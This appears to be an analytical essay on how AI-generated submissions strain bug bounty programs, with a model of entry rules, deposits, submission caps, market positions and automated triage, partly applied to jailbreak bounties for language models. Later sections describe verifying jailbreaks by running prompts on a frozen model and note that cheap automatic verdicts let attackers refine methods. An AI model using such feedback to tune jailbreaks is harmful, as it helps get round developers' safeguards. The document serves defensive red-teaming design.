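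Google first tried stricter rules in March, when it began demanding stronger proof for some reports on its open-source software and stopped paying for some less serious flaws, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and the "vast majority" were invalid. Google still accepts reports about ways to tamper with how it builds and distributes the software, and it has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

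Under its 2025 rules, Google paid between $101 and $7,500 for most flaws in the frozen category. It hasn't said what share of recent reports were valid. If 2% were valid and each check cost $500, Google would have spent $25,000 on checking for every valid report, more than three times the top of that range.

Not all the extra reports are bad. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), AI helped prepare 16% of the flaw reports sent to the security company in late November 2025 and about 66% the following spring. Intigriti, another bounty platform, has also had a surge in reports but says its data show no decline in quality.

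The formula above also leaves out the cost of fixing the problems that good reports describe. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that when HackerOne paused the program, it said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted.

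Jailbreak reports could easily flood a program in the same way, because a language model can rewrite one prompt a thousand ways, and a model's answer can look dangerous to someone who doesn't know the chemistry.

### Do stricter entry rules help the sponsor?

Most programs have responded by making it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues ask whether such rules help the organisation that pays for the program. Their model works as follows:

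1. The sponsor posts a bounty for severe flaws.
2. Outside experts weigh the expected reward against the costs of searching and of meeting the entry rules. They keep joining until one more would lose by it.
3. Experts and attackers decide how hard to search for the same flaws. If an expert finds one first, the sponsor pays the bounty. If an attacker does, the sponsor suffers a breach.
4. The sponsor also pays for triage, which grows in proportion to the experts' total search effort.

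The sponsor's cost is therefore

cost = expected breach damage + expected bounties + *β* × total search effort

where *β* is the triage burden per unit of effort. Stricter rules make it more expensive for experts to take part, but attackers never submit a report, so the rules don't affect them.

In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. Each remaining expert searches about 17% harder because there are fewer rivals, but total expert effort still falls by 60%, and so does the triage bill. Attackers face less competition, so they reach more flaws first and breach damage rises. The costs below are in the model's units, in which a breach costs 30 and the bounty is 20.46.

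| Triage burden (*β*) | Cost with loose rules | Cost with strict rules | Effect of the strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The two costs are equal at a *β* of about 0.211. Below that, the sponsor spends less on triage and bounties but loses more through breaches than it saves. This value means little by itself, but the table implies that at this point triage is about 13% of the sponsor's total cost under the loose rules.

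The threshold rises with the cost of a breach, from 0.118 when a breach costs 10 to 0.849 when it costs 100. In the second case, the strict rules drive away every expert, and they help only if triage under the loose rules is so expensive that the sponsor would be better off with no program. By this logic, a developer worried about biological weapons should be especially reluctant to deter experts.

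A platform might not notice the harm, because the average researcher appears to be doing better even though the group finds less. Each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The results change if the sponsor adjusts its bounty whenever the rules change. With *β* at 0.2, the sponsor's best response to stricter rules is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67, which keeps 42% of the experts. Its cost still rises, from 14.56 to 14.99. In the main example, stricter rules never help this sponsor, because it can reduce the number of experts more cheaply by cutting the bounty. Once *β* reaches about 0.30, its best choice is a bounty so low that nobody joins.

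Oyama and colleagues found an exception when entering takes so little effort that people take part even without a bounty. The sponsor then can't reduce the number of participants by paying less, and stricter rules can help. curl seems to be in this position, since it pays no one and still gets more than one report a day.

### Limits of the model

In the model, every report comes from an expert doing real work and costs the same to check, so there are no worthless reports. The model therefore captures the harm that entry rules do to good researchers but leaves out the rules' main purpose, which is to stop spam. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the recent flood of spam came from better AI tools, not from higher bounties.

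Oyama and colleagues chose the numbers to match an earlier model rather than data. In their model, an attacker gains 96 from a flaw, about three times what an expert earns, so attackers win most of the races. In practice, attackers exploit only a few percent of disclosed vulnerabilities. When they lowered the attackers' gain so that attackers won 5% to 50% of the races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. At a *β* of 0.2, the strict rules would then help the sponsor instead of hurting it.

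Experts and attackers may also be looking for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND, a policy institute, in which a second party independently found under 1% of flaws within ninety days and about 40% within fourteen years. If the two groups rarely find the same flaws, losing some of the experts helps attackers less.

A sponsor can still use the model's logic without knowing *β*. Stricter rules have certainly helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. Suppose the sponsor saves $300,000 a year but receives two fewer such reports. The rules were worth it if a breach would cost less than $150,000. Above that, the sponsor can't tell from this test whether they were, because attackers may not have found the two missing flaws.

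### Demonstrations, deposits, caps and reputation scores

The ideal filter would reject only worthless reports. Real ones also stop some honest finders, in different ways.

| Filter | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | GitHub requires proof that an attacker could cause real harm | Some failures are unsafe or illegal to demonstrate |
| Deposit | Cantina, a security platform, keeps the money if a report is spam | Excludes people without cash or a way to pay |
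| Submission cap | Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain software, allows newcomers one report a day until one earns money | People can open more accounts |
| Reputation score | The software project Node.js blocks researchers with no record on HackerOne | Excludes talented newcomers |

Requiring a working demonstration is the best way to filter jailbreak reports, because a finder with a real jailbreak can easily supply the prompt. GitHub asks people to validate their findings before submitting them, whatever tools they used. But requiring a demonstration can exclude serious failures. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no reward, because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. A finder who reports that a model can help make a weapon would have the same difficulty.

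Caps and reputation scores need some way to stop people from evading them by opening new accounts. Bugcrowd now requires proof of identity after ten invalid reports. Reputation scores can also keep out people a sponsor would want, such as the Melbourne lawyer who did well on Gray Swan's original platform. GitHub compromises by letting newcomers submit up to four reports while they build a record. Bugcrowd gives proven researchers faster triage instead of shutting out everyone else.

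A sponsor can also limit its total exposure by capping the number of reports it checks. With at most 100 checks at $500 each, the exposure on the jailbreak contract is $73,026. But if 1,000 reports arrive and only one is valid, checking 100 at random gives the sponsor a 10% chance of finding it.

Even small deposits work well. Suppose a valid report earns $5,000 and an invalid one forfeits the deposit. With a $50 deposit, anyone whose report has less than about a 1% chance of being valid would lose money on average. A $500 deposit raises that threshold to 9% and pays for the checks on invalid reports. A finder who is 90% sure of a report would lose only $50 of that deposit on average.

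The sponsor would then pay only for checking valid reports. If it stopped at the first valid jailbreak, its total exposure on the contract would be $23,526, no matter how many reports arrived. But it would also earn $500 by rejecting a valid report, so the forfeited money should go to an independent judge's checking fund. Cantina refunds deposits when it rejects a report made in good faith. This is fairer to honest finders, but the platform must pay for those checks and decide who was honest.

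### Does a market position work as a deposit?

Someone who trades on a false claim can lose money at resolution. On the jailbreak contract, raising the price from 10% to 30% puts $2,513 at risk. At first sight, this risk seems to deter spam.

The contract settles on whether anybody demonstrates a jailbreak, so a person who submits a worthless report and bets that a jailbreak will be shown still wins if somebody else has a real one. The stake can be tiny unless the sponsor sets a minimum, since moving the price from 10% to 10.1% costs about $11. If the sponsor requires a large position before checking a report, it excludes finders who can't afford one.

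Trading can increase the number of bad reports. Suppose the sponsor mistakenly accepts 0.5% of invalid reports. The speculator who raised the price to 30% holds 13,499 shares, so each extra report raises the expected value of those shares by about $67. If AI can write a report for a dollar, the speculator has a reason to keep sending them, and the sponsor has to pay $500 to check each one.

The sponsor also can't learn from a market position whether a claim is true, so an expert still has to read the answers. The sponsor can't settle the contract as "no jailbreak" until it has rejected every report that arrived in time. A separate deposit for each report is a better filter than a market position. The sponsor could waive the deposit for people with a good record, and for newcomers on their first few reports.

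### When automated checking changes the sum

Automated checking can make the loss bound much more useful by reducing the cost of each check. Suppose a program screens every report for $1 and passes 95% of valid reports and 5% of invalid ones to a human expert. If five of 1,000 reports are valid, the expert has to check about 55. Checking then costs about $28,000 instead of $500,000, and the total exposure on the jailbreak contract falls to about $51,000.

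But if the number of reports rises to 10,000 and only five are valid, the checking bill returns to about $262,000. The saving lasts only if the screening improves as fast as the number of reports grows. A 5% chance that the screening wrongly rejects a valid report also reduces an honest finder's expected reward, and the developer may never learn about the jailbreak. Finders should therefore be able to pay a refundable deposit for a human review.

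Security teams don't yet leave triage entirely to language models. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes how the software company Splunk uses AI for triage while people still make the final decision. A general-purpose model can summarise a report but can't judge it reliably until someone teaches it about the product, including the product's known false alarms and the rules for duplicates. To make reports easier to check, Google now prefers short ones with a test case that reproduces the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

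The sponsor's total cost falls most when a computer can run the entire check. For a jailbreak on a fixed list of questions, the sponsor can run the submitted prompt on a frozen model and have another model grade the answers, as Anthropic did in its public challenge. At $2 a check, 1,000 reports would cost $2,000, so the LMSR's loss bound would cover most of the sponsor's exposure. People would need to check only the reports that could win money. Software can also check whether a model recites a benchmark question by rerunning the prompt and comparing the text. It can't fully check a claim about biological weapons, where the expensive part is establishing whether the model's help would make a real difference.

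Cheap automatic verdicts let attackers test their methods. They would also be ideal training data for the firms that Bugcrowd accused of training their AI on its decisions. A sponsor could limit the number of attempts per person, or charge for each one and refund the fee if the report is valid.

The sponsor can also use AI to search for failures before paying outsiders. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's own web apps. If outsiders are mostly running similar tools, a developer could run those tools first, fix what they find, and then pay outsiders for the failures its own agents missed. Many of the remaining reports would take less work to reject, because the developer would have records of what its agents had already tested.
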